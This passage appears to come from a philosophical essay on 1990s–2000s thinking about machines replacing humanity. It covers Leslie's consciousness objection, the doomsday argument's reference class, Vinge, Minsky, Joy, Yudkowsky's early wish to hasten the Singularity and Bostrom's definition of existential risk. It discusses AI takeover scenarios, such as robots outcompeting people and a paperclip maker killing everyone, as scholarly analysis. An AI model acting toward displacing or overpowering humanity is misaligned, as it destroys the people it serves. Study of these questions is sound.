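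The entry on children is relevant to the opening case, where humanity also dies out for lack of children. Leslie included such an ending even without computers, and he took it seriously. In a review for *The Long View*, John J. Reilly (1998) reports Leslie's point that the human race would be extinct by 2400 if it had Germany's birth rate. Leslie evidently didn't think that an extinction had to hurt anyone to be a disaster. But nothing replaces the people in his example, so we can't tell from it whether good successors would make up for the loss.

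Leslie wrote about computers at greater length in *The end is nigh* (1996), an article that appeared a month before the book. He thought full-sized computers were a nearer threat than the tiny self-copying machines of nanotechnology, which he put two or three centuries away. Computers help control nuclear weapons, though governments keep the extent of this secret, and they run information systems that might break down catastrophically. If a faulty computer started a war that killed everyone, the result would be final extinction in Torres's sense.

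Leslie then turned to a different sort of danger. He wrote that people working on artificial intelligence often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century, and that several suggested it might be good if computers then replaced "absolutely all of us". At least one expert had announced that he was working towards this, and Leslie added that the computers might soon be working towards it too.

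Leslie doesn't name the expert. The description would suit Moravec, but the article takes up none of Moravec's arguments, including those about parents and children and about moving a human mind into a machine. Leslie objects that the machines might not be conscious.

Replacement was still on Leslie's list three years later. Between nanotechnology and a physics experiment that might upset a field filling all of space, the abstract of *Risking human extinction* (1999) lists "computers replacing humans entirely, as some people think would be desirable". Leslie mentions nobody who would welcome a plague or the loss of the ozone layer. A higher estimate of the probability of replacement would not have persuaded the people who hoped for it to try to prevent it.

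### Clever computers that feel nothing

Leslie's objection takes up one sentence of the 1996 article. He reports enthusiasts as claiming that computers could be smarter, happier and longer-lived than humans. A computer could be smarter without feeling anything, since being smart is a matter of what it can do, and it could last longer, as a stone can. But it couldn't be happier without having experiences, and Leslie thought it "far from clear" that a computer would ever be truly conscious, however smart it became. If it wasn't conscious, it wouldn't have a life worth living. He leaves the reader to conclude that humanity would then have given up its future for nobody's benefit.

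In writing "no matter how smart", Leslie rejects Moravec's step from modelling the world to being conscious, since a better model only makes a computer more intelligent. He claims that intelligence wouldn't show that computers were conscious, though he doesn't claim that conscious computers are impossible. The people who wanted computers to take over had offered little other evidence that they would be conscious.

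Leslie does not argue for this doubt in the article. Philosophers had several arguments available in the 1990s, and the best known was Penrose's claim that no computation reproduces human understanding. Another begins with the unity of experience. Someone who watches a fire and hears it crackle has a single experience that includes both, whereas a computer's operations happen in separate components, and it is hard to see what would join them into one experience. Some writers looked to quantum physics for an answer, because the parts of a quantum system can form a whole that no description of each part alone captures. In the article, Leslie relies only on the thought that intelligence and consciousness are different things, so one might exist without the other.

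That makes the objection hard to refute but also fairly weak. Leslie could accept Gray's point that a machine might be conscious, but his objection would then rest on the risk of an empty future, which some people would accept for a large enough benefit. Suppose the computers had a one in ten chance of being conscious and, if they were, their civilisation would contain a hundred times as much happiness as a human one ever could. Someone who multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability would find replacement ten times better than keeping humans.

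Leslie's article makes neither of two good replies to this calculation. The first is that nobody could ever discover that the gamble had failed. Unconscious computers might even publish papers about consciousness, and no person would remain to notice that anything was missing. The second is that people don't have to risk everything. If happy computers would be a good thing, humanity could build some and go on living beside them. Removing the last few humans would add hardly anything to the total happiness of a galaxy, and it would lose everything if the computers turned out to feel nothing. The hope that computers will replace "absolutely all of us" therefore needs some reason beyond a wish for more happiness.

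### If the computers were conscious

Leslie's objection in the article would no longer apply if someone proved that the computers would be conscious and enjoy their lives. Whether he had another objection depends on why he thought extinction was bad.

Leslie devoted part of the book to this question, and Reilly thought it by far the most valuable part. In the article, Leslie complained that many other philosophers treat ethics as a way of reducing conflicts between whatever people happen to exist. They hold that the merely possible people of future generations, who would never exist if the ozone layer were destroyed, cannot have anything as real as a right to be born. On that view, it is hard to say whom extinction would wrong, apart from the people it killed.

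Leslie particularly attacked John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) bases justice on fairness. According to Reilly, Leslie objected that fairness requires equal treatment but creates no particular duty to make people's lives better overall. Nor does it imply that a large population is better than a small one, or even than none, since an empty planet is perfectly fair.

Other philosophers go further and think an empty planet would be an improvement. Negative utilitarians hold that the aim of ethics is to reduce suffering. A few conclude that there should be no people at all, since any human population will include some who are unhappy. Leslie listed this doctrine in his catalogue under risks from philosophy, along with Schopenhauer's pessimism. The article treats such theories as another threat to human survival, provided people listen to philosophers.

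Leslie thought there was a duty to keep the human race in existence. Reilly describes Leslie's ethics as utilitarian and objective, meaning roughly that good lives make the world better as a matter of fact, not just opinion. On this view, the reason to have descendants is that their lives would be worth having, which is also a reason to have conscious, happy computers. If they would be happier than people and live longer, as the enthusiasts claimed, Leslie's principles seem to favour them. He doesn't draw this inference in the article, where he never considers what would follow if the computers were conscious.

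Some evidence suggests that Leslie would have accepted the inference. In a 1990 passage that Bostrom later quoted, he imagined the human race surviving for millions or billions of years, "no doubt in evolutionary much modified form", and he plainly regarded this as survival. In the 1996 book he saw nothing wrong with counting descendants who had three arms or godlike intelligence as genuinely human. If he accepted such descendants as human, he had no obvious reason to exclude ones made of silicon.

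The evidence on the other side is weaker. Leslie's 1999 list makes no exception for conscious computers, but it is a list of threats to humankind, and computers that replaced humans entirely would be such a threat even if they enjoyed their lives. He also listed annihilation by extraterrestrials, who would presumably be conscious. That entry shows that he did not think the existence of other conscious beings made up for a massacre of humans, but the opening case involves no massacre.

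His wording varied, too. In the 1996 article he attacked theories on which "the extinction of all intelligent life" would be no tragedy. In the abstract of *The risk that humans will soon be extinct* (2010), he urged resistance to philosophers who say the same of human extinction. A nuclear war that killed everyone would bring about both, at least on Earth, so for most of his catalogue the difference doesn't matter. But if conscious computers took over, intelligent life would survive human extinction, so Leslie's verdict depends on which phrase he meant. The argument about good lives fits "the extinction of all intelligent life" better.

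Leslie's strict negative utilitarian opponents would consider the computers he feared the best possible successors, since beings with no experiences can't suffer. They would consider conscious computers worse, and worse still if there were enough to fill a galaxy.

### The doomsday argument

Leslie's catalogue also includes the doomsday argument, a way of estimating how long humanity will last from the fact that you are alive now. He believed the argument should make people more worried about every risk in the catalogue. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised it in the early 1980s but didn't publish it, and Leslie gave the first clear account in print in 1989.

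Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, introduces the argument with two urns. One contains ten balls and the other a million, numbered from 1 upwards, and you don't know which is which. You draw a ball from the left urn, and it is number 7. The chance of that was one in ten if the urn is the small one and one in a million if it is the large one. If you started with even odds, you should now be 99.999 per cent sure that the left urn is the small one.

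Carter and Leslie proposed that people should reason in the same way about their own place in history. Roughly 60 billion humans have been born so far. If the human race ends soon, a person alive today has a fairly ordinary place among all humans who will ever live. If it spreads across the galaxy and lasts for millions of years, today's people are among the very first, which would be surprising. Leslie held that we should be reluctant to think ourselves so unusual while there is another explanation.

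The abstract of his 2010 article supplies figures. If humans spread across the galaxy, perhaps one in 100,000 of all the humans ever born would have lived as early as you. If they die out soon, about one in ten would have been your contemporaries, because of the population explosion. Suppose you start out fairly cheerful and give an early end a probability of only 1 per cent. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells you to multiply the probability of each outcome by the chance of finding yourself where you are if that outcome is true:

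- Early end: 1% × 1/10 = 0.1%
- Spread across the galaxy: 99% × 1/100,000 = 0.00099%

The revised probability of an early end is the first number divided by the sum of the two, or about 99 per cent. It is this high, despite the optimistic initial estimate, because the evidence favours an early end by a factor of 10,000.

One objection is that a Roman could have argued like this and been wrong. According to Reilly, Leslie answers that the Roman happened to occupy an unlikely position. A method that misleads a few people in unusual positions may still be right for most people who use it.

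Leslie's own estimates were far below 99 per cent. In the 1996 article he raised his estimate of the risk of extinction within five centuries from about 5 per cent to 40 per cent, which multiplies the odds by about 13. He was more hopeful in the book, where he put the chance of survival at perhaps 70 per cent. Bracewell complained that after so much discussion of probability, Leslie simply told his readers what he felt inclined to say.

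The left urn already contains either ten balls or a million when you reach into it, but if the world is indeterministic, there may not yet be a fixed total of humans for your position to be evidence about. Leslie accepted in the abstract of his 1999 article that the world probably is indeterministic and that this weakens the argument, but he thought enough of it survived to justify more concern about the threats on his list.

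### Whom the argument counts

The calculation refers to "humans", and the opening case shows why that is a problem. *Apocalypse not just now*, in the London Review of Books, dismisses the argument as a probabilistic illusion and states its conclusion as a higher probability that *Homo sapiens* will become extinct relatively soon. In Torres's terms that is terminal extinction, which replacement by machines would also bring about. Bostrom noticed this in 1996. He observed that we might "replace ourselves with computers", which he called mind children, Moravec's term, and asked who would then belong to the group that the argument counts. Philosophers call that group the reference class, and it contains everyone of whom you should think, "for all I knew, I might have been any of these."

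The result of the doomsday calculation depends greatly on whether it counts machines as well as humans. The following example uses Leslie's figures again but divides the early end into two outcomes, each with a starting probability of 1 per cent. In one, everybody dies and nothing replaces them. In the other, machines replace humanity and spread across the galaxy, where they become as numerous as humans would have been. The table gives the probabilities after the doomsday calculation.

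| Outcome | Before the argument | Counting only humans | Counting machines as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans spread across the galaxy | 98% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Everyone dies soon and nothing follows | 1% | 49.8% | 99% |
| Machines soon replace humans and spread across the galaxy | 1% | 49.8% | 0.01% |

If the doomsday argument counts only humans, it raises the probability of both extinction without successors and replacement by machines. Either would place you among roughly the last tenth of humans, and you can't infer from your position in history whether anyone came afterwards. The argument therefore supports a happy replacement by kindly machines exactly as much as it supports nuclear war. Someone who already thought replacement far more likely than war would become nearly certain of replacement, and would take the argument as good news if they welcomed that outcome.

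If machines count as well, your position would be just as surprising in a galaxy full of machines as in a galaxy full of people. The probability of replacement falls to one in ten thousand, and nearly all of the probability goes to humanity ending without successors. If someone accepts the doomsday argument, the more firmly they agree with Moravec that the robots would be a continuation of us, the stronger their reason to expect that there will never be many robots.

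Leslie's doubts about consciousness also matter here. A computer with no experiences doesn't find itself anywhere in history, so it is natural to leave it out of the reference class, while a conscious computer that wonders about its place in time seems to belong there. On this count, your own position in history favours replacement by unconscious computers over replacement by equally numerous conscious ones by a factor of 10,000. So if Leslie was right about both the doomsday argument and what makes a life worth living, replacement is much more likely to be the worthless kind, by unconscious computers. He doesn't combine the two ideas in the 1996 article, although they appear a few paragraphs apart.

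### Leslie's answer and his critics

Leslie discussed the reference class in his book, in pages that Bostrom (2002) quotes and criticises in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*. Leslie first thought that perhaps not much depended on the choice of class. He wrote that the doomsday argument can still give a warning about the next few centuries, when there would presumably be little chance of transferring human thought to machines in a way that led people to call the machines human.

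Bostrom objected first that many people who had thought seriously about the subject, including Moravec, expected machines with human-level thought within fifty years. His second objection was that even if the machines were a long way off, the difficulty of saying who belongs in the class might be a sign of a flaw in the argument.

Leslie's own article also creates a tension, because it reports that AI researchers expect computers to overtake humans within a century. Strictly, he can hold both views, since computers might overtake people without anyone wanting to call them human. But if those computers don't count as human, the argument supports a takeover by them as strongly as it supports humanity dying out.

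Leslie's main answer was that people may choose whichever class suits their question. Suppose the balls in the urn come in shades of red, pink and purple. There is no right answer to how pink a ball can be before it stops being red, but you can still count the balls between faint pink and dark purple if that is what you want to know. Leslie likewise thought it acceptable to count much-modified descendants as human, or to exclude them if you were interested only in people with intelligence like today's.

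A later defence of the argument, *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), uses latitude to make a similar point. Its author was born at about 56 degrees north and can rank himself by latitude among Scots, Europeans or everyone in the world. In each group, the number of people born further south is a reasonable guide to the number born further north. The answers vary with the group chosen, but they are answers to different questions.

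This works as long as the questions are different. "How many Scots are there?" and "How many Europeans are there?" can have different answers without any conflict. But the table above contains a single question, whether machines will replace humanity and spread across the galaxy, and the two ways of counting give it probabilities of about 50 per cent and 0.01 per cent, which can't both be right. Choosing how to define "human" is harmless when we are only deciding what to ask about. But the calculation also requires knowing which group you are, in effect, a random member of, and that doesn't depend on what we are interested in. Bostrom came to the same view in 1996, and thought this was the real problem in assessing the argument.

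He showed that the class can't be arbitrarily wide. Otherwise, someone might count oaks and humans together, notice how early he comes in the combined series, and conclude that there will be few oaks in future, which is silly because nobody could have turned out to be an oak. Bostrom's rule excluded beings that can't think at all. It would admit clever computers whether or not they were conscious, so it doesn't help with Leslie's worry.

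Ken Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, discusses a case close to replacement. God tosses a coin and creates ten humans if it lands heads, or the same ten humans and 990 chimpanzees if tails. You are one of the humans. If you might have been a chimpanzee, being human is strong evidence for heads, because on tails only one creature in a hundred is human. If you couldn't have been one, perhaps because chimpanzees can't follow philosophical arguments, the chance of heads is still a half. If we replace the chimpanzees with machines, the coin decides whether successors follow humanity. The chance of heads then depends only on whether you could have been a machine, and it is hard to say what sort of fact would settle that.

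The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, regards this dependence on the reference class as the argument's biggest problem. He notes that our descendants might colonise the galaxy only after they had started putting computers in their brains. If these implants exclude them from the reference class, the argument may not reduce the chances of colonisation. Neal's example is harder to dismiss than one about robots, because it concerns human descendants. It seems absurd that an implant should make such a difference to whether they colonise the galaxy.

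Making the class too narrow can also lead to absurd conclusions. If you count only humans born on or after your own birthday, you come first, and you could argue that the world is about to end. Leslie, following a suggestion from Carter, allowed this class. He thought the conclusion wouldn't follow, because the probability that humanity would end in the very week of your birth is so tiny to begin with. Bostrom replied that this starting probability is the same for every class, but each class shifts it by a different amount, so a low starting probability can't correct for them all. He preferred to forbid any class that people define by reference to themselves. A defender of the doomsday argument who leaves out machines then has to show that "biological human" wasn't chosen just because it describes the person making the calculation.

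In August 1998, the economist Robin Hanson emailed Bostrom to object to putting biological and postbiological minds in one class. He cited a passage in which Leslie considers whether it would be cheating to leave out everyone before humans split from the Neanderthals. Bostrom (1998), in *Re: Leslie's "The End of the World"*, answered that the passage was about making the class too narrow, not about widening it to include machines. As far as he knew, Leslie had never considered excluding postbiological minds for being too different. Bostrom suspected there might be "some kind of loophole" for people who hoped for a postbiological future, but he wasn't yet certain.

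A more drastic way out is to accept what Bostrom called the self-indication axiom, which holds that your existence is some reason to believe that the world contains many observers, because the more there are, the more chances there were for one of them to be you. *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (Kopf and colleagues, 1994) showed that this raises the probability of a crowded future by exactly as much as the doomsday argument lowers it. The probabilities in the table return to 98, 1 and 1 per cent, and it no longer matters whether the machines count.

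Leslie rejected the axiom. Suppose God tosses a coin once, creating ten people if it lands heads and one if it lands tails, and you find yourself alive. Under the axiom, heads is ten times more likely than tails. Leslie thought the chances were still even, because the extra people are merely possible if the coin lands tails, and merely possible people can't find themselves alive. He gave possible people much more weight in his ethics, arguing that humanity should continue for the sake of the lives they might have. The two positions are consistent, since a life can be worth creating even if the person who would live it doesn't yet exist. Kopf and colleagues disagreed with him about the coin. They discussed the subject with him at length and received long replies from Leslie, Carter and Richard Gott, an astrophysicist who had independently found a version of the argument, but they kept their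 objection.

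## Welcome and alarm among futurists, 1993 to 2001

Leslie worried that the computers replacing humanity might feel nothing. Other writers of the 1990s expected much the same machines and argued about whether people should mourn being replaced. Most of them had read Moravec and broadly accepted his forecast, so they can't have disagreed only because they expected different futures.

### Worse than extinction

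In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called the event the Singularity because he thought every existing model of the future would fail at that point. He admired Good's argument about self-improving machines but thought Good had avoided its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

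Vinge thought the time after humanity could be "pretty bad". The human race might become physically extinct, but he wasn't sure that was the scariest possibility. He drew an analogy with the many ways people use animals. A superhuman civilisation would still have plenty of work for minds of roughly human ability, and it might build them to order. Some would only process signals. Others might closely resemble people, except for a devotion to their task that would have put them in a mental hospital in 1993. None would be flesh and blood, but they might be the nearest thing to humans that remained.

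If *Homo sapiens* had died out by then, this would be terminal extinction without final extinction, like the opening case. The workers might be conscious, and they would be somewhat humanlike. Both traits usually make a successor more welcome, but here they make the future worse, because a humanlike mind can be miserable in ways that a simple machine can't.

The best outcome Vinge could imagine was for humans to "become their own successors" by enhancing themselves. They would remember where they came from, which might temper any injustice, and they would treat unaltered people kindly, perhaps even letting them feel like the masters of godlike slaves. Of the five grounds, this is closest to survival as uploads, though the person changes gradually and may never leave the original body. Vinge had hoped this route would also be clearly safer than building machines from scratch, but he admitted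 he couldn't show that it was. Humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a newly designed creature might be gentler than an enhanced person, in which case descent from humanity would be a reason for concern.

Even a good outcome troubled Vinge. He argued that a mind that never grows can't live for ever in any interesting sense, because after a few thousand years it would look like a repeating loop of tape. If it does grow, he asked, what fellow-feeling could it have with the soul it started as? He also expected superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves until it was unclear where one ended and another began. He concluded that the new era was "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame is based on the idea of separate minds that don't change.

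Vinge's reasons don't fully support this conclusion. Merging minds may make it hard to say who broke a promise or who deserves a reward, but we could still say, almost as easily as before, that a mind which spends its existence in misery has a bad life. Vinge used ordinary standards when he called the possible outcomes bad, and again when he consoled his readers that knowledge, memory and thought "need never be lost". That consolation relies on something close to continued achievement, and it would apply just as well to a future with no human survivors.

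### Becoming the machines

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky, whom Clarke had quoted in 1968 wondering whether people would want to control superior machines, was far more cheerful. In his Scientific American article *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) expected people to replace their worn-out organs, attach new devices to their brains and eventually replace every part of the brain. "We'll be making ourselves into machines," he wrote. He therefore saw little sense in asking whether machines would replace us, as if "us" and "them" were two groups, and recommended Moravec's idea of mind children instead.

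Minsky thought that what a person knows is small enough to copy. He cited Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research, whose review of memory experiments found that people learn and retain no more than about two bits a second. Someone who kept that up for twelve hours a day over a hundred years would acquire about three billion bits, less than a compact disc could hold. The brain has far more parts, but a million construction machines that each placed a thousand parts a second could assemble a trillion of them in under twenty minutes. The memory experiments tested memory for words, pictures and nonsense syllables. They did not measure temper or sense of humour, and Minsky acknowledged that they didn't much resemble real life.

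Minsky dismissed philosophers who said that machines would lack consciousness. He thought every such proof assumed what it set out to prove, the existence of a magical spark with no detectable properties. He explained human thought by the brain's many ways of representing a problem. When one approach fails, a person tries another, whereas the programs of the time stopped. If you saw a machine recover like that, he wrote, "you'd certainly think it was conscious." This doesn't answer Leslie, who offered no proof and doubted only that cleverness was evidence of consciousness.

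The article ends by answering the question in its title with "Yes, but they will be our children." This is surprising because a woman who survives replacing her brain piece by piece is still there, and no child has succeeded her. Minsky offered survival to people who convert themselves and descendants to everyone else, and the second offer may have been more relevant. When he tried out his ideas on several audiences, at least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already long enough, and they asked whether five hundred years wouldn't be boring. His scientist friends, though, said they could use many centuries. Minsky worried that so many people were resigned to death. If those audiences were at all typical, most people would refuse the operation and die, and the robots would be their children only in Moravec's sense.

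Minsky also asked, but did not answer, what the mind children should know, how many there should be and "who should decide their attributes". He said that traditional ethics pays too much attention to individuals and should also consider cultures and sciences. He also wanted to ensure that the long work of evolution didn't end in "meaningless waste". A civilisation of machines doing excellent science might satisfy him on that point even if no humans survived, so his optimism rests on continued achievement as well as on the machines being humanity's descendants.

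*Beyond Humanity* (1996), by the palaeontologist Gregory Paul and the artificial intelligence specialist Earl Cox, makes a similar promise more bluntly. In passages that The New Atlantis quotes, Paul and Cox sum up the present human condition as "First we suffer, then we die" and expect "a better and more competitive organism" to crowd humans out of their niche on Earth. They deny that this would end humanity, since it would end "only its physical existence as a biological life form".

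An organism that crowds people out does not save them from death. Paul and Cox's promise helps people who object to dying only if uploading preserves them and they upload in time. Otherwise it reduces to Moravec's argument about culture, which doesn't help someone about to die.

In his New Atlantis essay, Charles Rubin attacked the "we" in such promises. He doubted that anyone could recognise himself in a machine with a different sense of time, a perfect memory and new interests. He also thought that admirers of the robots' world were judging it by what humans want, when the robots might want something else. A lemur-like ancestor of humanity could not have pictured a good human life, and it would be terrified if dropped into ours. Rubin took this as a reason to distrust the enthusiasts, but it is an equally good reason to distrust their critics, since the ancestor's terror is no evidence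 that human lives are bad.

### Joy and the marsupials

Paul and Cox called the successor both better and more competitive. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had a reason to distinguish the two qualities. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), published in Wired, expanded a talk called *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, which he had given to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences the previous October. He traced his alarm to a conversation in a hotel bar in 1998, in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil said that people would become robots or fuse with them, and the philosopher John Searle objected that robots couldn't be conscious.

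Joy then read Moravec's *Robot* and quoted at length a passage he called "a textbook dystopia." When a land bridge formed between the Americas, northern placental mammals wiped out nearly all the southern marsupials in only a few thousand years. Moravec thought that superior robots in a completely free market would do the same to people. Robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until prices rose beyond human reach, and people who couldn't afford necessities would disappear. Governments might delay this for a long while by taxing the robots.

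Joy accepted the forecast as a serious possibility but rejected the reassurance that came with it. He thought that people who moved into machines would probably not remain themselves, or even human, and that the robots "would in no sense be our children". They plainly would be in one sense, because people would have made them, but Joy denied that this mattered. He thought that a robot's existence would not be like a human one in any way that people understand, and that humanity would therefore be lost along this path.

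Joy's other reason was that he thought people tended to overestimate their ability to design things, having struggled throughout his career to make software reliable. He suspected that his grandmother, a nurse who had distrusted the overuse of antibiotics, would have found it arrogant to design a "replacement species" while people still had trouble making simple things work.

Better engineering might answer the grandmother's objection, but the loss of humanity would be just as great if every robot worked perfectly. Joy spent more of the article on accidents, weapons and machines that copy themselves out of control, so it is hard to tell how he would have judged the opening case, in which nothing malfunctions and everyone is comfortable. His remark about children suggests he would still have counted it a loss.

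The article's most useful point about successors comes in its discussion of nanotechnology, where Joy quotes the engineer Eric Drexler's warning that tiny self-copying machines might spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. Drexler wrote that such machines could be less interesting than crabgrass, and that they might be superior in an evolutionary sense, "but this need not make them valuable." If something that dull could displace everything alive, then winning a competition is not evidence that the winner deserved to win. Moravec's example of the marsupials therefore explains how robots might displace people, but it gives people no reason to welcome the change.

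A passage in Kurzweil's book also disturbed Joy, and its author turned out to be Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning. Kaczynski imagined a small elite that controlled the machines and no longer needed anyone else. If its members were humane, they might use propaganda or other means to lower the birth rate until the mass of humanity died out. This is nearly as gentle as the opening case, although it leaves a few humans in charge. It seems much more sinister because one group has decided that everyone else should have no descendants.

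Joy proposed that people give up the most dangerous lines of research, as the United States had given up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Vinge had already argued that a ban would only ensure that somebody else built the machines first. They disagreed about whether anyone could stop, but Joy's proposal also depends on people wanting to stop. Someone who welcomes intelligent machines as humanity's "mind children" would see it as a request to give up having descendants.

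The computer designer Danny Hillis answered Joy before the article appeared, telling him over dinner that humans would merge with robots gradually and that people would get used to it. Moravec had told Platt the same about people who disliked the future he described. This is a poor answer because people can get used to things that are bad for them. Hillis gave a better one in a remark that Joy found in Kurzweil's book, saying that he was as fond of his body as anyone but would accept a silicon one if it let him live to 200. It is better because Hillis was describing something he wanted for himself, and Joy's distaste gave him no reason to stop wanting it.

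*Joy to the World* complains that Joy took his scenarios of dependence and displacement from Kaczynski and Moravec but didn't really explore Kurzweil's, in which people merge with their machines. This is fair, since Joy answered Kurzweil's hope in a few sentences, mainly by doubting that the people who merged would still be themselves. The doubt is reasonable, but Joy gave little argument for it, and the whole case for merging depends on those people remaining themselves. The novelist Robert Sawyer also replied to Joy, in The Globe and Mail. When Sawyer reposted the piece in *Bill Joy, 15 years on* (2015), a reader remarked that he had agreed with Joy about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Other people told Joy that his worries were not new and that universities were full of bioethicists studying them. Joy didn't think this was a reason to stop worrying, and it is no reason to think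 that replacement would be good.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence, began as an enthusiast. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, written in 1998, he recalls borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from a library and reading that the world would one day "pass beyond our understanding". He decided at once that Vinge was right, and then knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published the essay "Staring into the Singularity". *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a message to a mailing list, announced the essay as an attempt to convey how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. It also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

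Those two claims are hard to reconcile, because it is strange to hurry to create smarter beings if nobody can understand what they will do. The word "interim" suggests how Yudkowsky reconciled them. People don't know what life is for, but a greater intelligence might find out, so the sensible thing in the meantime is to create one. In blog posts from 2008, he reconstructed his early reasoning along these lines. He had reasoned that if some things really are right, a sufficiently intelligent mind will discover what they are and do them, and that if nothing is right, no choice matters, so anyone making plans can ignore that possibility.

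The young Yudkowsky welcomed the machines because he expected them to have the correct values, whether or not humans shared them. This reason is unusual and doesn't quite fit any of the five grounds. Someone who relies on shared values, by contrast, hopes that the machines will care about what humans care about. Under Yudkowsky's argument, human survival has no special protection, because if the machines concluded that humanity should give way to something better, they would be right.

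The argument has two weak steps. Intelligence may not lead to moral truth, even if such truth exists, and a mind that finds it may not care about it. Some people know that cheating the elderly is wrong and do it anyway, and their intelligence makes them better at cheating.

Yudkowsky had called it futile to discuss life after Vinge's Singularity, but in *Singularity Analysis* (1998) he offered "educated guesses" about it. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) then set out how to bring the Singularity about. Programmers would build a "seed AI", which would begin less intelligent than a human and redesign itself repeatedly until it reached the level "where it can decide what to do next". Yudkowsky wanted it finished by 2010, preferably by 2005, because he feared nanotechnology, which he considered the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. Like Good in 1965, he looked to artificial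 intelligence to save humanity.

The plan covers funding, open-source software and publicity in some detail, and includes the option of moving the project to Australia or China if American legislators obstructed it. But its statement of purpose leaves the most important decision to the machine, which is sensible only if greater intelligence brings good intentions.

Yudkowsky helped to found the Singularity Institute in July 2000. In a note added to the plan, he called much of it obsolete, citing the timetable, the open-source method and the idea of starting an industry. He attributed the changes largely to a better understanding of how to build a seed AI. The deeper change came with his work on what he called Friendly AI, which he published at book length in 2001. He now held that a good outcome would depend on the machine's goals, and that its designers had to get those goals right because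 intelligence alone would not supply them.

By his own account in 2008, he came to this view indirectly. He had begun working on machine morality as a contingency plan, in case there was no moral truth for a superior mind to discover. At first he regarded this as an improvement to his old strategy and didn't admit that the strategy was mistaken. But the more he worked on how a machine could come to have good goals, the less he could believe that it would acquire them on its own.

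Yudkowsky's later position denies both of the weak steps. In a list that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes, he holds that intelligence can serve more or less any goal, that AIs "are not automatically nice", and that moral internalism, the view that anyone who recognises a moral truth will be moved to act on it, is false. Caplan, though a critic, agreed that AIs aren't automatically nice. On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to forget the word "Singularity", which had acquired unsavoury connotations, though he still expects machines to exceed the human limit on intelligence very soon by the standards of history. The institute's founders had meant to bring about an intelligence explosion as quickly as possible, but *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe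 from such an explosion.

Good had also turned from hope to fear, but because his forecast had changed. Yudkowsky still expected the intelligence explosion, but it looked like a threat once he gave up a belief about how intelligence affects a mind's goals. This change doesn't by itself imply that the human species is indispensable. A machine with good goals might allow the opening case if people freely chose to have fewer children and were happy with what they were leaving behind. By 2001 Yudkowsky had moved the decision from the machine to its designers, but it was still unclear what they should choose. He published his best-known answer in 2009.

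### What would count as failure

None of these writers gave a definition that others could use to sort good replacements from bad ones. Vinge thought the ordinary standards might not apply. Minsky wanted to avoid "meaningless waste" but didn't say how to recognise it in a society of machines. Joy feared both the extinction of the species and the loss of its humanity, but people who had moved into machines might end the species without agreeing that they had lost their humanity.

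Yudkowsky came nearest in his 1999 plan. He defined failure as any event that "sterilizes Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the Solar System", because this would permanently prevent the Singularity. Success required at least one being of greater than human ability with enough power to prevent catastrophe. The opening case easily passes both tests, since the machines are capable and nobody has destroyed anything. A paperclip maker that kills everyone also avoids failure, if an intelligent machine counts as intelligent life. Yudkowsky added that most people would want to share the Singularity with as much of humanity as possible, so billions of deaths "would probably count as at least a partial failure". The paperclip maker would then probably be at least a partial failure, but only because it killed people. If it waited for the last human to die of old age and then turned the galaxy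 into paperclips, it would not be a failure under the definition.

Without an agreed definition, even the numerical estimates were hard to compare. When Joy asked how high the risk of extinction was, he quoted in one sentence Leslie's estimate of at least 30 per cent and Kurzweil's belief that humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through". Kurzweil hoped that people would get through by merging with their machines. If everyone did so, Kurzweil's optimism would have been justified, but Joy would have considered the same outcome the loss he was warning about.

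## Bostrom's 2002 definition and how it sorts machine successors

Joy and Kurzweil could disagree about whether humanity would survive the same future because neither had defined survival. Bostrom, then at Yale, soon supplied a definition. He had been asking since 1996 whether mind children belonged in the doomsday argument, and he thanked Leslie, Hanson and Joy for comments or conversation. He cited both of Moravec's books, but only on computing power and superintelligence (an intellect far beyond human ability in nearly every field). He did not discuss Moravec's claim that the robots would be humanity's offspring.

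In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) first sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. A harm can be terminal without being fatal. Bostrom counts a life sentence as terminal for the prisoner, who loses the chance of the sort of life he wanted.

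The formal definition extends this idea to everybody. An existential risk is one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition does not mention the human species, so whether a machine takeover counts as a disaster depends on what its terms include, and Bostrom explains some of them much better than others.

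### Taking the definition apart

"Earth-originating" describes where intelligent life began, wherever it lives now. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why someone might want such a phrase. Location has no moral importance in itself, so an empty Earth would not be a catastrophe if people had moved to other planets and prospered there. But the death of everyone from Earth would be a catastrophe even if an unrelated civilisation carried on elsewhere in the universe.

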